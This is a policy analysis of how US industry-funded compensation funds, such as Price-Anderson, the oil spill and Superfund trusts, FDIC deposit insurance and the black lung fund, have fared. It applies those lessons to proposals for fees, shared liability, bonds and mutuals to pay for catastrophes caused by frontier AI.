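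Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents or pay for them in full. Supporters reply that victims have an assured source of money and probably get paid faster than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021), a draft report for the NRC, concludes that the law has met its aims at "negligible cost to the public". It notes that the government has had effectively no duty to indemnify large operating reactors since 1982. But the "negligible cost" is only what taxpayers have paid so far, and protection against a very rare loss has value even if nobody has needed it yet. Experts at American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the policies, contributed significantly to the report.

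The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Three reactors released radiation, so a similar accident in the United States would have a combined liability limit of $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about the other $42 billion.

The size of the subsidy depends on how often an accident would exceed the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of core damage at 5% over ten years, apparently for all US reactors together, which is about 0.5% a year. If one such accident in 50 did $100 billion of damage above the cap, the expected uncovered loss would be $10 million a year, or about $105,000 per reactor. If one in five did, the loss would be just over $1 million per reactor, about as much as a single-reactor site now pays for its insurance. The two sides could therefore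 disagree about the subsidy by a factor of ten even if they agreed on every past claim.

Removing the liability cap might not bring victims more money. A utility that lost its main asset in an accident might go bankrupt long before paying $16 billion, and without the Price-Anderson Act its victims would have no claim on other reactor owners. Japan did not cap the liability of Fukushima's operator, and the government still had to provide financial support. Victims lose the most from the cap when the owner at fault could afford to pay more. Congress could keep the shared premiums and make that owner liable for the remaining damages, though the industry still considers the limits a condition for building new reactors.

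### The oil spill fund

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund collects money before spills happen. Its main source of income has been a tax, most recently nine cents a barrel, on domestic crude oil and imported petroleum products. The Coast Guard's National Pollution Funds Center manages the fund.

When oil reaches the water, the center can pay for the clean-up immediately, without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. People who have lost property or income normally claim first from the company responsible. If it does not settle within 90 days, they can claim from the fund, and the government then tries to recover the money from the company. This arrangement worked after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill because BP was rich enough to repay the fund, which could then spend no more than $1 billion on a single spill. If the company responsible were bankrupt, the fund would bear the loss.

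The tax that finances the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has lapsed repeatedly. It expired in 1994, and Congress did not restore it until 2006, when the fund had fallen to $485 million. It lapsed again after 2017 and after 2018. The fund had recovered to $9.6 billion by the end of September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The IRS confirmed that the tax expired again on 31 December 2025, and Flow Water Advocates' *Congress must reinstate the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF)* was still calling for its return in 2026.

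Whenever the tax lapses, the fund permanently loses that revenue unless Congress backdates the tax. During an earlier lapse, a KPMG tax specialist told Argus Media that backdating was very unlikely, because refiners and importers usually pass the tax on to their customers and could hardly collect it from them later. Argus Media also reports that environmental groups wanted to tax cargo ships, which the fund covered although they did not pay into it.

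### The Superfund trust

The Superfund trust pays to clean up hazardous waste sites when the EPA cannot find a polluter able to pay. If the agency finds one later, it can seek repayment. The trust does not compensate people who became ill from living near a site.

From 1980, taxes on crude oil and certain chemicals financed most of the Superfund trust, and Congress later added a tax on corporate income. All of these taxes lapsed at the end of 1995. The EPA kept spending the accumulated money, which had almost run out by 2003, and general tax revenue then covered most of the cost. Congress decided the amount each year, so the clean-ups had to compete with other federal spending. Between 1999 and 2013, annual funding fell by almost half after adjusting for inflation, and the EPA completed fewer projects.

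Congress restored Superfund's chemical taxes from July 2022 and its oil tax from January 2023, but did not restore its tax on corporate income. The chemical taxes expire at the end of 2031. The oil tax has no end date, rises with inflation, and is 18 cents a barrel in 2026. Oil companies still pay it on crude, although the separate oil spill tax has lapsed.

During the 27-year gap in the oil tax, some companies that had profited from the pollution paid nothing into the trust, and taxpayers who had no part in the pollution made up the difference.

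### Deposit insurance

The FDIC, the independent agency that handles failed American banks, insures each depositor for up to $250,000 per bank. When a bank fails, the FDIC usually gives customers access to their insured money within a few days and then recovers what it can by selling the bank's assets. The Deposit Insurance Fund covers the shortfall.

Banks pay into the FDIC's Deposit Insurance Fund every quarter. The FDIC sets each bank's rate according to its size and risk, using inspectors' ratings and financial data, so a weak bank's rate can be several times a strong bank's. Becoming safer lowers a bank's rate but not the per-barrel tax an oil company pays.

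The FDIC's deposit insurance fund held $163.5 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Shah's *FDIC-Insured Banks' Q3 Earnings Grow Y/Y, Asset Quality Holds Steady*. That was 1.50% of insured deposits. The fund can be this small because most banks survive even a bad year, and failed banks still own loans and buildings that the FDIC can sell. In the third quarter, banks paid in $3 billion and the fund earned $1.3 billion in interest.

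If the reserve ratio falls below the legal minimum of 1.35%, the FDIC must adopt a plan to restore it. The ratio can fall without any bank failing, as it did in 2020, when deposits grew rapidly during the pandemic. The resulting plan ended in the second quarter of 2025, according to Gentry's *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*. The FDIC's long-run target is 2%, which its *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026* leaves unchanged.

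The fund has also run out of money, and after a wave of bank failures it was about $21 billion in deficit at the end of 2009. The FDIC charged banks a special fee and made them pay three years of premiums in advance, which raised about $46 billion. The agency could borrow from the Treasury but did not need to, and no insured depositor lost money.

When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the government protected all their depositors, including those with far more than the $250,000 insurance limit. The FDIC recovered the extra cost, initially estimated at about $16 billion, through a special charge on larger banks. Other banks, rather than taxpayers, therefore funded protection that the failed banks had never paid for.

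A separate fund for savings and loan associations failed in the 1980s. Its managers worked for an agency that both regulated and promoted the industry. Collecting premiums did not help, because the agency let many insolvent firms stay open while their losses grew. Taxpayers eventually paid about $124 billion.

### Insurers that pay for a failed rival

Every state has guaranty associations that protect policyholders when an insurer fails. Insurers must join to do business in the state. After a court orders a failed insurer to be liquidated, the association takes over the insurer's unpaid claims up to a limit, often $300,000, and bills its other members according to how much business they do. Most associations do not build up a large fund beforehand.

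Suppose insurers in a state collect $2 billion a year in premiums and one fails, leaving $50 million of covered claims. If state law limits each year's charge to 2% of premiums, the association can collect only $40 million in the first year. A surviving insurer with a tenth of the market pays $4 million that year and $1 million the next. The limit keeps one failure from causing others, but some claimants may have to wait.

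Member insurers usually hold most of the seats on the association's board, and the state's insurance commissioner supervises it. Insurers therefore have a large role in managing the money, although state law specifies which claims they must pay. Many states also let insurers deduct the charges from their taxes over several years, so the public pays part of the cost without any vote to rescue an insurer.

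The choice of members can cause disputes. Penn Treaty, which sold long-term care insurance, went into liquidation in 2017. Health insurers paid much of the bill, including some that had never sold long-term care insurance, while life insurers that had sold it paid relatively little. State regulators then revised their model law to divide such costs more evenly between the two groups and include more health plans.

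### A fund that never caught up

The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays benefits to coal miners disabled by lung disease when their former employer cannot or does not pay. The Department of Labor runs the programme, which is funded by a tax of $1.10 per ton on coal from underground mines and $0.55 per ton on coal from surface mines, up to 4.4% of the sales price. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026) reports that 7,709 miners received benefits from the fund or a coal company in 2024.

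Congress wanted the coal industry, not taxpayers, to bear the cost, but the tax has never raised enough. GAO found that the fund had borrowed from the Treasury almost every year since 1979, its first full year. Interest added to the debt, which stood at $5.1 billion in September 2024, according to Insurance Business' *Fourth Circuit shifts black lung claim to trust fund*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* records that Congress has at various times raised the tax, changed who qualifies for benefits, and refinanced or forgiven debt.

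Revenue from the tax depends on how much coal companies sell today, but the fund owes benefits to miners who breathed in dust decades ago. When production fell, the fund lost income and still owed those benefits. The tax rate also fell temporarily in 2019 and 2022 before Congress made the current rates permanent. Appalachian Citizens' Law Center's *Black Lung Benefits Report* (2026) argues that the permanent tax can support annual increases in benefits. These increases would help miners whose payments lose value through inflation, but the tax could fail to cover them if coal sales fell again.

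Bankruptcies further weakened the fund's finances. The Department of Labor let some coal companies insure themselves with little collateral, and GAO estimated that three of their bankruptcies left the fund with about $865 million of obligations. Alpha Natural Resources, whose self-bonds had also proved weak, accounted for $494 million of that and had put up only $12 million in collateral. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2024) found that the department had tried to fix the problem but stopped after running into difficulties.

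The fund can pay even when a solvent company should have. In the case Insurance Business describes, the Department of Labor had named the wrong mine operator and could not substitute another on appeal, so the fund took over the claim. The fund also pays for its own administration, for which the department's *Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* budgets about $90 million in fiscal 2027.

### The fund that BP created

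BP's fund, by contrast, had plenty of money, but many claimants did not trust its administrator. In June 2010, two months after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, BP agreed with President Obama to put $20 billion into a trust over several years. Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, took over individual and business claims through the new Gulf Coast Claims Facility.

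The trust had its own trustees, so BP could not simply take the money back. But Feinberg decided how much each fisherman or hotel owner received, and BP paid his law firm, at first $850,000 a month. Feinberg had told people that he was independent, but in February 2011 federal judge Carl Barbier ordered the facility to stop describing itself as neutral or completely independent of BP. Claimants who accepted a final payment generally had to give up their right to sue.

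The facility was fast, paying more than $6 billion to about 220,000 people and businesses in roughly 18 months. The Justice Department later requested a review, which led to another $64 million for about 7,300 claimants. That was only about 1% of the total, but the reviewers mainly checked whether staff had followed the facility's own rules, not whether those rules were generous enough. In 2012 a court-supervised settlement replaced the facility.

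BP's fund is also a poor guide to what a weaker company could do, because BP could afford $20 billion and was under intense political pressure to promise it. Nobody had agreed beforehand how much the company would contribute or who would manage the money, and the President could not have negotiated a similar promise from a company bankrupted by the disaster.

### What made funds last

A levy's reliability and the power to change it both matter. The FDIC can raise premiums without a new law, which helped it recover from the 2009 deficit. Congress let the oil and Superfund taxes expire, and legislators have little reason to vote for a tax after years without a major disaster. The coal tax continued at varying rates but did not rise automatically when benefits exceeded the fund's income.

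Separating the manager from the payers matters most when the manager has wide discretion. BP's administrator had to judge how much income people had lost, so it mattered who paid him. A guaranty association's board has less freedom because state law sets limits on claims, which may explain why these associations have lasted even though insurers largely run them. But an independent manager can still be too lenient with the industry, as the savings and loan failures showed.

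A clear purpose lets a manager estimate how much money the fund needs. The oil spill fund can spend only a limited amount on each spill and can demand repayment. The black lung fund became harder to plan for each time Congress changed who could receive benefits. The 2023 rescue of uninsured depositors also expanded what the deposit fund covered, but the FDIC could charge banks for the extra cost.

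Public backstops differ mainly in how well the law defines them. The FDIC can borrow up to $100 billion from the Treasury and can repay it from future premiums. The black lung fund can also borrow, but it lacks the income to repay the debt, so borrowing only postpones the shortfall. The NRC can advance money against premiums that nuclear plant owners already owe. For damage above the nuclear cap, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary, but does not specify an amount or a source of money.

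These funds differ in too many ways for anyone to prove which feature mattered most. None has faced a loss larger than the combined wealth of the companies that pay into it.

| Fund | Who pays, and when | Current or latest figure | Who manages it | Who may claim | What happened when money ran short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Reactor owners; insurance before, shared premiums after | About $16.3 billion per accident, mostly not collected in advance | Private insurers, under NRC rules | People harmed outside the plant | Second layer never used; Congress decides above the cap |
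| Oil spill fund | Oil companies, before; spiller repays after | $9.6 billion in September 2024; tax expired in December 2025 | Coast Guard office | Governments, and people the spiller has not paid | Balance fell to $485 million before the tax returned in 2006 |
| Superfund trust | Oil and chemical companies, mostly after the pollution | Oil tax of 18 cents a barrel in 2026 | EPA | Mainly the EPA, for clean-ups; not people who became ill | Taxpayers covered most costs and work slowed |
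| Deposit Insurance Fund | Banks, before; special charges after | $163.5 billion in September 2026 | FDIC | Depositors, normally up to $250,000 per bank | Banks paid three years of premiums in advance |
| Guaranty associations | Surviving insurers, mostly after | Usually no large standing fund | Boards of insurers, under state supervision | Policyholders and people with covered claims | Annual limits can delay payment |
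| Black lung fund | Coal companies, through a continuing tax | $5.1 billion of debt in September 2024 | Department of Labor | Disabled miners and surviving dependants | Treasury loans, some of which Congress forgave |
| BP claims fund | BP alone, after the spill | $20 billion promised in 2010; claims facility closed in 2012 | Trustees held the money; Feinberg decided claims | People and businesses harmed by the spill | Did not run short; a court-supervised settlement replaced the facility |

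## Deciding who would pay into and manage a fund for AI disasters

No frontier developer has to pay into a disaster fund today, but researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to make developers pay for catastrophes. Some proposals raise money before a disaster, through a fee or a bond. Others make developers pay only after injured people have gone to court. All of them depend on facts that developers mostly do not have to disclose now.

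### A fee for every training run

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Cristian Trout proposes a compulsory government insurance programme. A developer would pay a fee for each training run above a size threshold, and in return the government would cover the developer's liability for specified disasters. The threshold and the fee would depend on "effective compute", the number of calculations in the run multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms. A company that learned to train an equally powerful model with half the calculations would therefore pay the same fee.

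A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate its probability. Suppose the agency puts the damage from one disaster at $1 trillion, and the experts think a training run of a certain size has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it. The fee for that disaster would be $100 million. Developers would have to answer the latest survey before training a new frontier model. They could use their answers to share what they know about a danger without revealing the secrets behind it.

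Trout criticizes the fees that US nuclear operators paid for government indemnity because they depended on a reactor's maximum power rather than on how safely the operator ran it. His own sample survey question has a similar weakness. He asks only how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster, so two developers with very different safeguards could pay the same fee. Trout also mentions individualized fees, but experts could set those only with audited facts about each company's safeguards, test results and incidents. Even then, a company that weakened its safeguards after releasing a model would owe nothing more until its next training run.

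The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing. To set a project's total funding, the government takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum. If one developer gives $7 million, the project receives $7 million and the government adds nothing. If seven developers give $1 million each, the project receives $49 million, of which $42 million comes from the government. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, but it gives developers a reason to back one another's projects just to collect the match, so Trout wants safeguards against collusion.

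Money spent on research is not available to victims. They would have to rely on the government's promise to pay them, probably with taxpayers' money.

### Making rivals pay the remainder

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives more detail on the plan for joint liability modelled on insurers' guaranty associations. Each company would cover a share of what a failed developer could not pay, based on how risky the company is. A formula might approximate that risk from the company's computing power, its AI revenue and the number of parameters (adjustable values) in its models.

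These all measure size, so a developer could double its spending on safety without reducing its share. The FDIC's formula for banks, by contrast, includes inspectors' ratings. To reward care, Friedman's formula would need comparable safety results checked by an outsider. The scheme would also need audited figures for each company's cash and insurance, because the other companies would owe nothing until that company had used up its own resources.

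That condition preserves the responsible company's incentive to be careful, but Friedman thinks it could backfire. The company might be close to an important safety discovery, and if it went bankrupt, a less scrupulous buyer could acquire its staff and technology. He therefore considers triggering the payments earlier, perhaps as loans that the company would have to repay. An earlier trigger would weaken the company's incentive to be careful unless it actually repaid the loans.

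Friedman expects developers to watch one another more closely once they share the costs. They might agree on audits or share tools that prevent dangerous behaviour, and he suggests an antitrust exemption to remove legal doubt about such agreements. But rivals cannot easily observe one another's work, so an audit report that all of them could read would matter more here than in Trout's programme. The scheme also adds nothing if courts find that the developer at fault was not liable.

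### Liability without proof of fault

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) addresses that problem. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the model bill in July for state legislatures to adopt. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would have to pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

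The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Casualties and damage can accumulate over 12 months, so 100 separate deaths caused by one model in a year could qualify. The state AI safety laws count only single incidents. Victims also would not have to show that the model acted without human control, so an attack that criminals directed step by step could count.

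A victim could collect the full amount from any developer responsible for the model, including the maker of an earlier model it was built on. That developer could then recover part of the money from the others. A company that released its model weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version. The bill would exempt customers and independent businesses that build products with the model, and would cancel contracts that make them cover the developer's liability.

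According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies hold the evidence. Strict liability removes the need to prove negligence, but victims still have to prove that a particular model caused the harm, which would require the developer's logs and a record of who had modified the model.

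The bill contains no fund, insurance requirement or cap on damages, so a developer could still owe more than it could pay. The bill would work better alongside Friedman's scheme, which requires other companies to share what a developer owes but has no rule for deciding whether the developer is liable.

### Charging for a disaster that nearly happened

Gabriel Weil wants courts to make AI developers pay for harm they risked but did not cause. In his AXRP interview, he gives the example of an AI system that does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse. The court would award the victims ordinary compensation, then add punitive damages for the disaster the developer had risked.

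Suppose the developer had taken a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, a figure that US regulatory agencies use, that risk has an expected cost of $1 billion. Most developers that take such a risk may never have an accident that reaches court. If only one in ten has one, the punitive award has to be $10 billion for these developers to pay an average of $1 billion each.

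Weil's example also includes a one in a million chance of human extinction. Valuing eight billion lives at the same rate would add $80 billion to the expected cost and $800 billion to the award. An award that large would bankrupt most developers, and they would again ignore whatever part they could not pay. The method is therefore more promising for large accidents than for extinction, even apart from the problem of pricing extinction.

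Under current US law, punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary compensation. Trout adds that juries' estimates would vary widely, and that companies might see spending on lawyers as a safer investment than spending on safeguards. Weil replies that the estimates only have to be roughly right on average, and that juries would have an easier job than regulators, who must know both how large a risk is and what to do about it.

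Juries would need to know what the developer knew when it released the system, so dated test results and internal risk assessments would be the most useful disclosures. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so a manager who dismissed the danger would still have to persuade a cautious insurer to provide coverage. But Weil understood in 2024 that policies reached only about $10 billion, just enough to cover the smaller award in this example.

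### Bonds tied to a safety score

Under the AI Frontiers proposal for catastrophe bonds, each developer's annual payment to investors would include a surcharge based on an independent "Catastrophic Risk Index", so developers with better safety practices would pay less. This proposal depends on disclosure more than the others do, because the index would need outside audits and public technical data from every developer.

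The bonds could pay out quickly if an easily measured event triggered them, or more accurately if a court first decided who was liable. AI Frontiers suggests combining the two, so that a specified technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court ruling would release it. This would secure the money early, but victims would still have to wait for the ruling.

The initial $350 million to $500 million would cover at most 0.1% of a $500 billion disaster. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still cover no more than 1%. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. The bonds might therefore be more useful for rewarding good safety scores than for compensating victims.

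Whoever sets a fee, a premium or a bond payment needs some estimate of the losses. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, which would help insurers price ordinary accidents. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could at least show how much insurers disagree about those risks.

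### When seven developers share a $500 billion loss

Suppose seven developers, each worth $200 billion, have promised to contribute 10% of their value after a disaster, but have set no money aside. One of them then causes a disaster that does $500 billion of damage.

| What happens | Each contributor pays | Total | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven keep their value | $20 billion | $140 billion | $360 billion |
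| The disaster halves every developer's value | $10 billion | $70 billion | $430 billion |
| The same, and the responsible developer pays nothing | $10 billion | $60 billion | $440 billion |

A law could fix the contribution at $20 billion instead of 10%. Each company would then have to raise a fifth of its reduced value, probably by selling shares while investors were trying to sell theirs. Covering the whole loss would take about $71 billion from each of the seven companies, which is 36% of what each was worth before the disaster and 71% of what it was worth afterwards.

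The nuclear industry's shared premiums are easier to collect because each one is small. An owner owes at most $165.9 million per reactor for an accident, less than a hundredth of the $20 billion each AI developer would owe in this example, and can pay over several years. The pool covers 95 reactors, so a default on one would remove only about 1% of the money, while the failure of one developer would remove a seventh. Some companies own many reactors, so a single company's default could remove more than 1%, and a bad accident could threaten the whole industry's revenue. But reactor owners would need to raise about $16 billion in total, compared with $140 billion for the AI developers.

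Collecting the money in advance would protect it from a fall in the developers' value. If each of the seven developers paid $2 billion a year into a separate account holding government bonds, the account would contain $140 billion after ten years, ignoring interest. If a disaster happened in the second year, only $28 billion would be available. The government could lend the fund more and recover the loan from later fees, but repayment would depend on the income of companies that had just lost half their value. The black lung fund similarly relied on future income from coal to repay its debts, and never cleared them.

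### Matching the manager to the use of the money

A fund could compensate victims, pay for research and safeguards that prevent disasters, or finance an emergency response. It should keep a separate account for each purpose. Otherwise, claims after a disaster could use up the money for safety research just as developers were learning what had gone wrong, or years of research grants could leave too little for victims.

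| Manager | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Protection of the money | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Limited at first, but can use classified tests | May favour its own country's developers | Weak if legislators can divert it or let the fee lapse | Strong powers at home, few abroad |
| Mutual owned by developers | Strongest | High, especially over claims | Members may want refunds after quiet years | Can cover foreign members, but cannot control outsiders |
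| Independent trustees | Must hire it | Low if developers neither choose nor pay them | Strong if the law separates the money from developers' assets | Can pay foreign victims, but cannot stop a model |
| International body | Broad, if countries share information | Between member countries | No single country can take it, but members can stop paying | Widest, but only where countries join |

Independent trustees are best suited to pay compensation. A mutual's owners would save money whenever it rejected a claim, and a government might put its own citizens first. Trustees could apply payment rules that legislators had written in advance. The law should require a court to appoint them and the fund to pay them, to avoid the doubts about independence that surrounded BP's claims administrator.

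A mutual has more to offer in prevention. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes one that would enforce standards, organize peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, scholars agree that mutuals tend to prevent losses better than insurers with outside shareholders. Members understand one another's work and have their own money at stake, and they can lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do. In theory, national compensation funds that charge a flat fee are worst at preventing losses.

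This evidence comes from other industries, and its main advocates, Dattani and Trout, have an interest in the result because both work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. US nuclear operators have traditionally sold electricity in separate regions, while AI developers compete for the same customers and have more to hide from one another. As a counterexample, Friedman cites large American law firms that compete for clients but still insure one another through mutuals.

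Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom the Institute for Law & AI quotes, doubt that liability insurers will price AI safety risks in ways that make developers reduce them. Trout concedes that pricing each company's risk would be very hard. But insurers can also refuse cover unless a company adopts a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do when they require more than a password to log in. Even crude prices based on a company's size could discourage it from deploying systems too quickly.

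A mutual could also weaken standards. When courts decide negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, an insurer that covers the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping everyone's standards low. Strict liability removes that incentive because members pay for the harm regardless of how they compare with one another. The Future of Life Institute's bill would therefore make a mutual more trustworthy, although it does not propose one.

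Trout doubts that developers would form a mutual without pressure. He would require the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes and ban them from using subsidiaries that insure only their parent. If they failed to form a mutual, the government would force the insurance industry to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. Since $2 billion is only 0.4% of the loss in the seven-developer example, the mutual's inspections would matter more than its payouts.

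A government agency can have both the legal powers and the ready cash that an emergency requires. It could order hospitals to disconnect from a dangerous model and pay for replacement systems the same day, before anyone had decided who was liable. It would need permission in advance to borrow. Governments can also test models for their ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks and, as Trout and colleagues suggest, share summary results with insurers. Leung and colleagues think a government backstop could absorb the largest losses but has the weakest political prospects for now, because no AI disaster has yet pushed governments to create one.

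A pandemic caused by AI would harm people in countries that had no developer to tax and no power over the developer responsible. An international body could compensate these victims under a treaty. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds already do this for tanker spills, with money from companies that receive oil by sea, but the United States has not joined. A fund for AI would be much weaker without the United States, where many of the largest developers are based. Until a treaty exists, a national law could at least let trustees pay foreign victims.

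### Objections to a common fund

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that bonds, insurance and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody can pay after extinction, so the article calls for licences, independent tests and the power to stop development. A fee charged beforehand could still help by making a developer cancel a training run that the fee made unprofitable. For example, a $1 billion fee would stop a run that would earn $500 million, but a $100 million fee would not. But nobody can defend a particular price for extinction, so fees are better suited to smaller catastrophes. Weil accepts that no policy short of a ban would prevent a disaster from a system that everyone had good reason to think safe.

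Another worry is that a developer that had paid $100 million might argue that it had bought the right to take the risk, and the public might agree. Legislators can reduce this danger by stating that payment does not excuse a company from any other duty, much as the Future of Life Institute's bill preserves existing claims for negligence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February and separate from the state's audit law, would instead protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A negligent developer that published both could therefore avoid compensating its victims.

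Some industry officials have called for a US government backstop for AI liability, according to Hindustan Times. Capping developers' liability or covering their largest losses for free would subsidize the risk. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the US terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy, has encouraged companies to take less care. They prefer to make developers pay for a backstop and meet security requirements in return. Trout also argues that a high cap does little harm, because companies would take few extra precautions if they were liable for losses above it. But in Baker's model, counting everyone's losses almost tripled safety spending, so a cap could discourage much useful spending. A government could avoid that by limiting what the other developers owe while leaving the responsible one fully liable.

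Fees could also entrench the largest companies. Suppose $2 billion of cover costs 10% a year, or $200 million. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 40% of its revenue on fees, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.4%. Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less cover if they limit their activities, but a small laboratory can still train a dangerous model and has less money to pay for the damage. He would also ban in-house insurers, partly to protect smaller developers, because the largest companies would otherwise insure themselves and leave everyone else to pay the market price. Members of a mutual would have good reason to exclude a reckless newcomer, but they could also exclude a careful competitor. The law should therefore make the mutual admit any developer that meets published safety standards, and let rejected applicants appeal to a regulator.
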